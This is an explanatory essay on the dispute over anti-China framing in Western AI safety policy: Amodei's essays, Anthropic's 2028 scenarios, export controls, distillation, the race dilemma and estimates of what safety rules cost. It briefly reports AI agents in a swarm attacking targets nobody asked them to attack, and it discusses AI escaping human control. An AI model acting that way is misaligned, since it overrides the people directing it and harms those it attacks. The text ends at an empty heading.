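# Anti-China framing in Western AI safety debate: the accusation, the defence and the evidence

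## What the accusation says and where the dispute came from

Many Western AI companies and officials, and some safety researchers, describe AI development as a contest in which democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China. Critics in China and the West respond that this framing presents political or commercial aims as safety concerns. The two sides clashed in September 2026. On the 12th Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for a slowdown in AI development and for curbs on China. He thought a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the world. Two days later a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, as ABC News reported in *Beijing hits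 back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

The free-world framing is narrower than the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are racing for AI dominance, whether or not political values are involved. President Trump stated the race narrative in its simplest form on the day between the essay and the reply: "whoever wins AI, wins." In both cases, critics object to the use of China in arguments about risk. Their charge, called "the accusation" below, is that Western AI safety arguments reflect hostility to China, or serve people who gain from that hostility, more than they reflect evidence.

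### The technical terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American examples include Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek build powerful models that often cost less to use. Developers train a model by using software to adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model does well on large amounts of text and other data. Training takes a lot of computing power, or compute, and so does running the finished model for millions of users. Compute comes mainly from advanced chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres.

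Governments care about chips because they are easier to control than ideas or engineers. Chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and customs officers can stop them at a border. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) close the gap with the United States. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces current US policy partly to the idea of controlling chips, which specialists call compute governance.

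The legal instrument is export controls, which limit the sale of certain goods abroad. Here they are chiefly US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls leave gaps because traders can smuggle chips, and a Chinese company can rent time on chips in a third country without importing anything. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted Washington to act against both practices.

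An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese statements usually say "open source", a looser term. A developer that has released the weights cannot recall them or see what people do with the copies. It also gives up the usual way of making money from a model, which is to keep the weights on its own servers and charge for access, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their frontier models. Arguments about open weights therefore involve both safety and business, and it is often hard to tell which a speaker has in mind. Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whose blog post went viral in China, wants the most advanced AI supplied to everyone openly and cheaply, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do it.

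Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to give similar answers, which can cost far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely do this with their own models. US companies call it an attack when a competitor does it at scale through fraudulent accounts. In early September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and, according to ABC News, added that many AI companies commonly use the technique. The technique is common, but that does not answer the charge, which concerns how particular companies got access to the models.

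### Four claims in one

Critics of the free-world framing tend to make four claims together. They say that the picture of China is false or exaggerated, that the people who present it have commercial or political motives, that those people judge democracies by a softer standard, and that the framing distorts policy and research. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A Global Times report on Amodei's essay, reprinted by People's Daily as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), combines several of them. The Chinese experts it cites call the threat "groundless", attribute Amodei's position to business interests, and object that such talk turns a shared problem into a zero-sum one.

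Part of the dispute over the picture of China is about facts. Public records, chip counts and tests of models can help answer how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, how many advanced chips Chinese companies have, what the state wants from AI and how it already uses AI on its own population. The rest is a prediction about what would happen if China led, for which the evidence is much thinner. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks in which capabilities China would lead, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He finds that Amodei asserts a "grave danger" more than he demonstrates it. Yet he agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, so one can doubt the prediction without believing that China is harmless.

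To show a commercial or political motive, a critic needs evidence of what the speakers stand to gain, whether they held the view before it benefited them, and whether they keep to it when it harms their interests. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that the company faces growing competition from cheap Chinese open models, and Anthropic is also preparing for a possible stock market debut at a very high valuation. But since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are headquartered in China, which loses it customers. Amodei has also likened the Trump administration's plan to sell advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (The Irish Times, 2026), which someone seeking favour in Washington would be unlikely to say. None of this is decisive, since keeping chips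 from Chinese competitors could be worth more to Anthropic than the customers it turned away.

Even a proven motive would not make the claim about China false. Motive matters when the public has to take the speaker's word. Only Anthropic can see most of what happens on its own servers, so its interest is a good reason to want outside confirmation of what it says about distillation by Chinese competitors. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a statement about published Chinese law, which anyone can look up. The accusers have interests too. The Global Times is a state-run newspaper, Liu Shengyu works for a competitor of Anthropic, and Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic, is a technology investor.

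The complaint that American conduct is held to a softer standard predates the current models. In July 2019 The Intercept mocked American worries about losing the AI race to China, saying that the technology had helped Beijing build systems of social control and that the United States was "still competitive" in that field. The complaint can be tested by checking whether the same speaker condemns the same conduct in both countries, whether that is surveillance, military use or the concentration of power in a few companies. Amodei does so at least in part. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, a passage that Axios highlighted in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a May 2026 paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic defended its focus on the CCP by calling it the regime most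 able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism. Critics can check that claim about capacity, but it does not address how a government in Washington might use the same tools. Evidence of a double standard would justify judging American conduct more harshly, but it would not change the facts about China.

Whether the framing distorts policy and research is a question of cause and effect, and probably the hardest of the four to settle. A rule that legislators dropped or weakened after the China argument appeared, or research partnerships that ended solely for that reason, would be better evidence than a senator who mentions China before voting against a bill, because the senator might have voted the same way anyway. The mechanism is at least plausible. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies to Amodei the security dilemma from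 international relations, in which one country arms in defence, its neighbour sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. That can happen even if the first country described its neighbour accurately. People can also accept a policy and reject the rhetoric around it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on Amodei's January essay, agrees about export controls but thinks that an aggressively adversarial framing will not lead to good outcomes.

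### Who is speaking

China's Commerce Ministry took Amodei's essay as further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Stan said the ministry was treating an executive's personal blog post as White House policy. Trump had played down calls for a slowdown the day before. People on all sides often lump individuals and governments together in this way, which hides large disagreements about what AI will do.

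*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by those expectations. Holders of the dominance doctrine expect that whoever first builds superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field) will gain enough power to overrule all other states. Holders of the extinction doctrine expect equally fast progress but think humanity will lose control of the AI. Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power. The winner's nationality therefore matters far more to someone who holds the dominance doctrine than to someone who expects the winner to lose control.

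Many safety researchers hold views close to the extinction doctrine, and their arguments rely little on hostility to China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, and his team have published a sequel in which the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway AI self-improvement, which delays superintelligence until 2040. He discusses it in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. There are exceptions. The texts that Amadori and colleagues cite for the dominance doctrine include *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and others, and *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which has a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail".

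The AI companies also differ among themselves. Anthropic combines both fears. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if export controls gave the United States a two-year lead, its companies could perhaps spend six months of it making their systems safe. He conceded that the plan might be futile. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX later endorsed Amodei's September essay, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). But in December 2025 Anthropic was still, by its own account, the only frontier company to refuse customers because of Chinese ownership.

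National-security officials mostly talk about theft and military advantage, and far less about losing control of AI. In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing from American AI labs "on an industrial scale", and Beijing said there was no evidence for the charge (Zhou, 2026, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*). In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes former US officials who favour AI safety talks on security grounds, because Washington would learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

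Industry lobbyists and investors, by contrast, have used China to argue against regulation. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Facebook and Google were warning that Chinese engineers would build the technology first if governments limited what the companies could build. The charge of self-interest fits this group far better than it fits a researcher who wants a treaty with Beijing. The groups overlap, though. Amodei worked on AI risk in 2016, years before he ran a company with revenue to protect, and he now writes as a safety advocate, a businessman and an adviser on national security in the same essay.

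### Chronology

- **July 2019:** Talk of an "AI race" with China has reached the Democratic presidential debates and the technology companies.
- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that rivals leading American models at reasoning.
- **September 2025:** Anthropic stops serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate.
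- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order to hamper state-level regulation of AI companies.
- **January 2026:** Amodei argues that democracies must outpace autocracies, yet carefully, in the summary of Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.
- **April 2026:** The White House accuses China of industrial-scale theft from AI labs.
- **May 2026:** The two governments agree at a summit in Beijing to hold new talks on AI safety.
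- **Early September 2026:** Three US security agencies issue their advisory on distillation.
- **12–14 September 2026:** Amodei publishes his essay, and Beijing replies.
- **Late September 2026:** The two governments agree on a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and on a dialogue due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
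- **November 2026:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announces the start of the dialogue, in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026); Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again calls for coordination with China together with export controls.

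## The case that democracies must stay ahead

Amodei's pairing of talks with chip restrictions comes from an argument that he and others have been building since 2024. Put together from the versions of its best-known advocates, it runs like this:

1. Powerful AI is near. By "powerful AI", Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do remotely through a computer. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), thought it likely if existing trends lasted only another year or two.
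2. Such AI removes an old limit on repression. Dictators have always needed many people to watch, censor, arrest and shoot, and those people can refuse. Soviet special forces did so in August 1991, when the leaders of a coup wanted them to storm the Russian parliament. Automated surveillance and weapons would obey, so a regime that had them might never fall.
3. The leading country gains power over the others. It can set the terms on which the world uses AI, and it can apply its models to weapons, cyberattacks and military planning before its rivals have a defence.
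4. China is the only authoritarian state near the frontier. It has the engineers, the money and the ambition, and its government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance.
5. Compute is the lever, because companies in democratic countries design and make the best chips.
6. Democracies should therefore use chip controls to widen their lead, and then negotiate. A long lead gives them time to make their own systems safe and gives Beijing a reason to accept limits.

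Some of these claims have much more evidence than others. Anyone can check that China has AI developers close to the American ones and that Russia and Iran do not. The claim about repression is a forecast with a clear mechanism, but it applies to every government, as Amodei accepts. The claim that a lead in models brings military and political power is harder to support, because nobody has yet seen a lead as large as he has in mind. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes it, arguing that power has gone to the countries that spread a new technology through their economies. The conclusion also requires the lead to come before the talks. Someone could accept the other claims and still think that trying to widen the lead would spoil the talks.

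### How the argument developed

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, already contained most of this case. He thought it plausible that AI would match human researchers by 2027 and that automated researchers would then compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He compared the resulting military advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which used far more modern weapons to destroy a large Iraqi army within weeks. He thought China could still win because it can build power stations and factories quickly and because American AI companies guarded their secrets badly. He wanted the United States to have a lead of a year or two, because a lead of only a month or two would leave it no time to deal with the dangers of superintelligence. He argued that from a position of strength it could offer China a share of the benefits in return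 for limits on the technology.

A month later Sam Altman made a simpler version of the argument in an op-ed for The Washington Post. He described a choice between a democratic AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one, and he saw no third option. He asked for better security at AI companies, heavy investment in data centres and power, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI stood to gain from the investment in data centres and power, whether or not it was good for the country.

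Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, is mostly about cures and economic growth. On world politics, he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it also helps with propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, deny it to adversaries, build up military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for support. He hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually prefer to take the bargain. He wrote little there about safety rules that both sides might accept. He ordered his priorities similarly in his statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which Anthropic published. His first demand was that democratic societies lead in AI, partly by governing the chip supply chain.

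Amodei linked safety and competition more closely in his January 2026 essay. In a passage that Axios quoted, he wrote that China was second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. He thought a halt was impossible because authoritarian countries would keep going even if all companies in democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law. He could not see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop when the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal. He did think a milder slowdown was possible, because democracies that denied autocracies chips for a few years could use the time gained to build AI more carefully.

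By June Amodei had turned the entente into a programme. He imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses that could, for example, put 10 million of them to work on military strategy and another 10 million on drone manufacture. He suggested that a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. That gap took about five centuries to open, so the analogy depends on the large assumption that AI will speed up the development of military technology more than a hundredfold.

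Members of his coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. He called two pending export-control bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. He suggested that the United States ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic use, stop the government from buying personal data in bulk, and give people facing government action the right to use AI as capable as the government's own. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. China could in principle join, though the CCP would have to give up tools it now uses to govern.

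The Decoder, an AI news site, read the June essay as Cold War logic. A commentary from the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, objected more specifically that a biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system out of control, would threaten countries inside and outside the coalition. Amodei could reply that a coalition is a start and would reduce the number of places where such accidents can happen, but safety rules without China would leave out the second most important developer, which already builds models close to the frontier.

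### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic had meanwhile published the most detailed case for staying ahead in *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the one it prefers, Washington has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If an American company released a model in 2028 that was as big a jump, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies would use that time to repair their systems and set the rules. American AI would run most of the world economy, and Chinese companies would find customers only in a small group of autocracies.

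In the other scenario, Washington has failed to close the gaps in its controls or has loosened the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but Beijing deploys them faster than the Americans deploy theirs. Cheap, good-enough Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, and the Chinese military's hackers gain more access to infrastructure abroad. Anthropic's introduction is more alarming. It describes Chinese companies catching up and "even overtaking America", whereas in the detailed scenario they stay slightly behind and make better use of what they have.

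In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", which is not far from the gap of a few months in its bad scenario. That scenario is therefore close to the existing balance, but set at a time when more depends on it. Both scenarios follow from American policy, with strict controls producing a long lead and lax ones a near-tie. The paper has no scenario in which China catches up despite strict controls, through its own chips or cheaper training methods, and none in which an American government abuses a long lead.

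In response to the point about Chinese chips, Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The measure, total processing performance, adds up the calculating power of all the chips, so it reflects both their number and their quality. Huawei's percentage could fall even if it made more chips each year. The figures also don't show the balance between the two countries, because Google and Amazon make their own chips and Chinese developers also use smuggled chips, rented ones and those of other suppliers. For the countries as a whole, Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington strengthened its restrictions.

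Chinese and US models are only months apart. Anthropic credits Chinese engineers with world-class talent but thinks their companies keep up by getting round the rules. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The paper also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which US law allows. Anthropic also attributes the companies' progress to distillation, a claim that China's government and several critics dispute.

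Arithmetic may explain part of it. If each doubling of compute raises capability by a similar amount, a huge ratio in compute amounts to a fairly modest delay. Suppose American developers quadruple the compute behind their best models every year, and Chinese developers always have one-eleventh as much. Chinese developers would then reach any given level of compute log 11 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years later, or about 21 months. That is within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months, for which the paper offers no calculation. The delay would be shorter if Chinese developers trained more efficiently, learned from American work, or devoted a larger share of their chips to their best models.

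Anthropic, however, thinks an early advantage could grow, because more compute lets a company run more experiments and find better methods, and models that do research will help build their successors. This is plausible and probably the best reason to care about a one-year lead. Still, even a 24-month lead would be shorter than the three-year gap in Amodei's analogy of swordsmen and Marines.

The paper ends by asking American policymakers to do three things. The first is to close the gaps in the chip rules (smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment) and fund enforcement. The second is to restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation, for instance through a law that explicitly forbids fraudulent distillation and makes it easier for American companies to share what they know. The third is to promote exports of American AI, so that other countries build on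 American hardware and models before Chinese suppliers win them over. All three would help Anthropic against competitors. The third comes close to ordinary trade policy, and a month later Amodei wrote that the instinct to spread America's "technology stack around the world" underrates what AI is. The two positions are compatible if the exports go to members of a coalition, though their emphasis differs.

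The central claim for the safety debate is that a close race makes both sides less careful. If Chinese models are level or just behind, the argument goes, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. As evidence, Anthropic points to weaker safety practices in China, where only three of 13 leading developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and to CAISI's finding that a DeepSeek model was far easier to misuse than American ones. This evidence helps show how bad it would be if a Chinese company led, but it doesn't show that a close race makes companies less careful. Better evidence for that would be companies cutting tests short when a foreign competitor draws near. Anthropic's nearest competitors are also American, so a two-year lead over China would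 not reduce the pressure that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic put on one another.

Anthropic takes some care to separate the CCP from the Chinese people. It says that it deeply respects the Chinese people and China's AI researchers, that it does not seek to undermine their interests or ingenuity, and that it worries about any powerful authoritarian system with frontier AI. This answers the charge of hostility to a people, as far as a declaration can. The distinction is harder to keep in the policies. Anthropic treats every developer in China as being under the party's "jurisdiction and control", so the chip rules it wants would apply to a university spin-off as much as to a military supplier. If a government can compel any company to hand over its model, the company's own intentions become less important. But the rules would still hold back the people Anthropic praises. The paper also blurs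 the line between party and people when it calls the CCP the "only country besides the US" with well-funded AI labs at the frontier.

### The September essay

Four months later Amodei argued that a lead was not enough and that AI development should slow down. He published the essay on his personal website a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that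 within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Both reasons concerned American companies, including Anthropic, rather than China.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three parts. First, Anthropic would immediately give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and governments should require other companies to do the same. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government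 help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter summary of the essay, lists four possible agreements with Beijing in order of difficulty. Amodei considered a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible. He thought that testing models before release through a global standards body would be hard to enforce, and that a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles, was borderline feasible. He considered a full pause unlikely any time soon. In January he had seen no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, so even this cautious list was a change in his position.

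Until there is such an agreement, pacing in the democracies is "limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian regimes, according to Amodei's essay, as quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If the Americans slowed by more than that lead, he argued, "CCP-associated projects" would pull ahead. Those projects would risk losing control of their AI, and if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wanted to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling, remote access, unauthorised distillation and the theft of model weights. In a passage quoted by the Global Times, he wrote that these measures, if done well, would slow China enough to widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", the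 period in which he expects AI to matter most in world politics.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of inconsistency for treating AI as something that might escape human control when he writes about safety, but as an obedient weapon when he writes about China. This is not quite fair, since Amodei mentions both dangers in the same passage. His contrast between the two countries is easier to fault. He writes that US companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks that Chinese projects would run. Shultz calls this untrue and notes that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of worrying model behaviour that same week. Amodei himself had opened the essay by describing a serious failure at one American company and admitting that similar but less severe ones had happened across the industry.

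### The charge of contradiction

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while asking Washington to hold China back. People who argue that democracies must stay ahead have roughly three replies.

Supporters of staying ahead first argue that a lead gives companies time to work on safety. If American companies are six months ahead and slow down by six months, they lose their lead. If chip controls set Chinese developers back by a further year, the Americans can slow down by the same six months and still be a year ahead. On this view the restrictions make the slowdown possible, and a government that sold China the chips would leave its own companies no time for safety. The reasoning is coherent, but each month of slowdown still uses up a month of lead. Amodei promised that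 pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or "the United States' lead in AI", which can only be true if China slows by at least as much as the democracies do. The controls may also take effect too late. Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already own, so a ban on new ones works gradually, whereas the swarm Amodei feared was 6 to 12 months away. Curbs on remote access might work sooner.

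Another reply is that strength makes agreement more likely. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage, because it then has something it can offer or withhold. The Cold War gives this mixed support. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms limits with it, so containment and agreement can go together. But the SALT agreements came after the Soviet Union had drawn roughly level in long-range missiles. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused and kept building its own bomb.

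The remaining reply is that rivals can cooperate on particular dangers without trusting each other. Amodei's main example is biological weapons. "Even the Chinese don't want that," he said in an interview in which he also called his position on China hawkish. Shultz found the word "even" telling. In September the two governments agreed on an incident hotline, which Amodei praised in his November essay. The agreement is some evidence for his view, since many chip controls were still in place. But a hotline requires little of either side, and Beijing has not accepted any limit on what its companies may build.

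His position on a full pause has shifted. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first and that companies could build it safely. On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause on frontier development if it were global, verifiable and included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. That condition addresses his objection that a pause is infeasible and the fear that China would build the technology first, but it is less clear whether he still considers a pause undesirable.

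## The case that competition with China rules out a slowdown or strict rules

Amodei wants American companies to use part of their lead for safety. Others in Washington and Silicon Valley agree that China getting ahead would be disastrous, but conclude that the United States cannot risk slowing down or regulating strictly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes and disputes the remark. Bessent also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026).

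### The dilemma

Suppose that the United States and China must each choose whether to hold back or race, and that neither can see what happens in the other's data centres. An American official might rank the four outcomes like this, with 4 the best for the United States:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 3: both are safer, and the American lead survives | 1: China takes the lead and builds the dangerous systems anyway |
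| **The US races** | 4: the US pulls far ahead | 2: the danger is high, but the US keeps its lead |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by racing. If officials in Beijing rank their own outcomes the same way, both countries race, although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise and neither can catch the other.

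Someone who fears losing control of AI would rank the outcomes differently, preferring that both countries hold back because racing ahead alone could still end in catastrophe. Suppose both holding back is worth 10 to the United States, racing alone 6, both racing 3 and holding back alone 0. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States should do so when 10*p* > 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 3/7 (about 43%). With these invented values, a government that took the danger seriously would still race if it gave China a one-in-four chance of holding back, so Bessent's argument does not depend on thinking AI harmless.

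Some evidence suggests that China is unlikely to agree to a slowdown. Curi and Caputo noted in *Scoop* (2026) that China's Foreign Ministry pushed back against American companies' calls to slow down. But Amodei's plan combined a slowdown with curbs on China, so Beijing's reaction does not show how it would answer an offer that bound both countries equally. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to ask China directly. It pointed out that Bessent's objection assumed China would refuse, so Chinese cooperation might change his answer, though possibly nothing would.

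Bessent evidently thinks the US and China can share some safety practices without either slowing down. In May he said that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the US was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In November he said that he expected the new dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

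### Its best-known advocates

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wanted America to win the race so that its way of life would not give way to "the much darker Chinese vision". *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery's essay against such fears, quotes that line. Andreessen proposed to deal with the risks of AI by developing and spreading it as fast as possible. His firm invests in AI companies, so he stood to gain from that policy.

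Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warning European governments against excessive regulation. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, but most of the speech was about opportunity, jobs and European rules. He addressed competition with China more directly that May, when he wondered in a New York Times interview what would happen if America paused and China did not.

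President Trump has used two arguments that do not fit together well. On 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He accepted that some guardrails were possible and thought winning would help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). The first argument is that competition with China forces the United States to run a risk, but if there is hardly any risk, as the second implies, the country would have little reason to slow down even if China did not exist.

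Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took a milder position that weekend. He wanted "some guardrails" but didn't want America to lose its edge over China. Whether the United States can have both depends on how large that edge is and how much the guardrails would reduce it.

### How much a safety rule costs

US officials' estimates of the country's lead over China in AI range from three months to about a year. Bessent put it at three to six months in April 2026 (Curtis, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). In late May he said that China was "trailing substantially" (IANS, *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*). Trump estimated the lead at about a year in September (Mills, 2026, *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*).

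In late 2025 Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, estimated the cost of safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He sympathises with the safety movement, but the essay assumes that there is a race and that America should win it. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. They would mainly require the biggest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

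His calculation goes as follows:

1. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries, a large company might spend $25 million.
2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. Testing would therefore add at most about a thousandth.
3. People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs.
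4. The next round of demands, for outside audits and for chips that report their location, might add another 1%.
5. America has about ten times as much compute as China. After a 2% rise in costs, it could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. On that basis, cutting the advantage by a factor *f* costs log₁₀ *f* × 12 to 24 months. A fall from 10 to 9.8 therefore costs three to six days. The same conversion gives a rough price for the larger losses that he considers:

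| Change | Time lost |
|---|---|
| Current safety bills and the next round (2% of training costs) | 3 to 6 days |
| Ten rules that each add 10% to training costs | 5 to 10 months |
| Chip sales that cut the compute advantage from 10 times to 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

Even if the lead is only three months, the delay in the first row would use up no more than about 7% of it. The second row comes from a worst case that Alexander raises himself, in which his estimate is ten times too low and many such rules accumulate. He admits that this could tip a close race, and it could erase the entire lead that Bessent described in April. But he argues that chip exports matter much more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about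 twice as much if Washington let China buy advanced chips.

Alexander makes an exception for rules on the use of AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination and to let people appeal. He thinks such duties could discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI at all. A lead in chips would not make up for that, and he expects China to be strongest at putting AI to use across the economy. The competition argument is therefore more convincing against laws like Colorado's than against safety tests for a few very rich companies.

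He also doubts that safety rules would slow America down relative to China at all. SB 53 requires companies to say how they protect unreleased model weights, and the same protection keeps out Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. Both benefits depend on how much Chinese developers gain from stolen weights and smuggled chips.

### The best reply to Alexander

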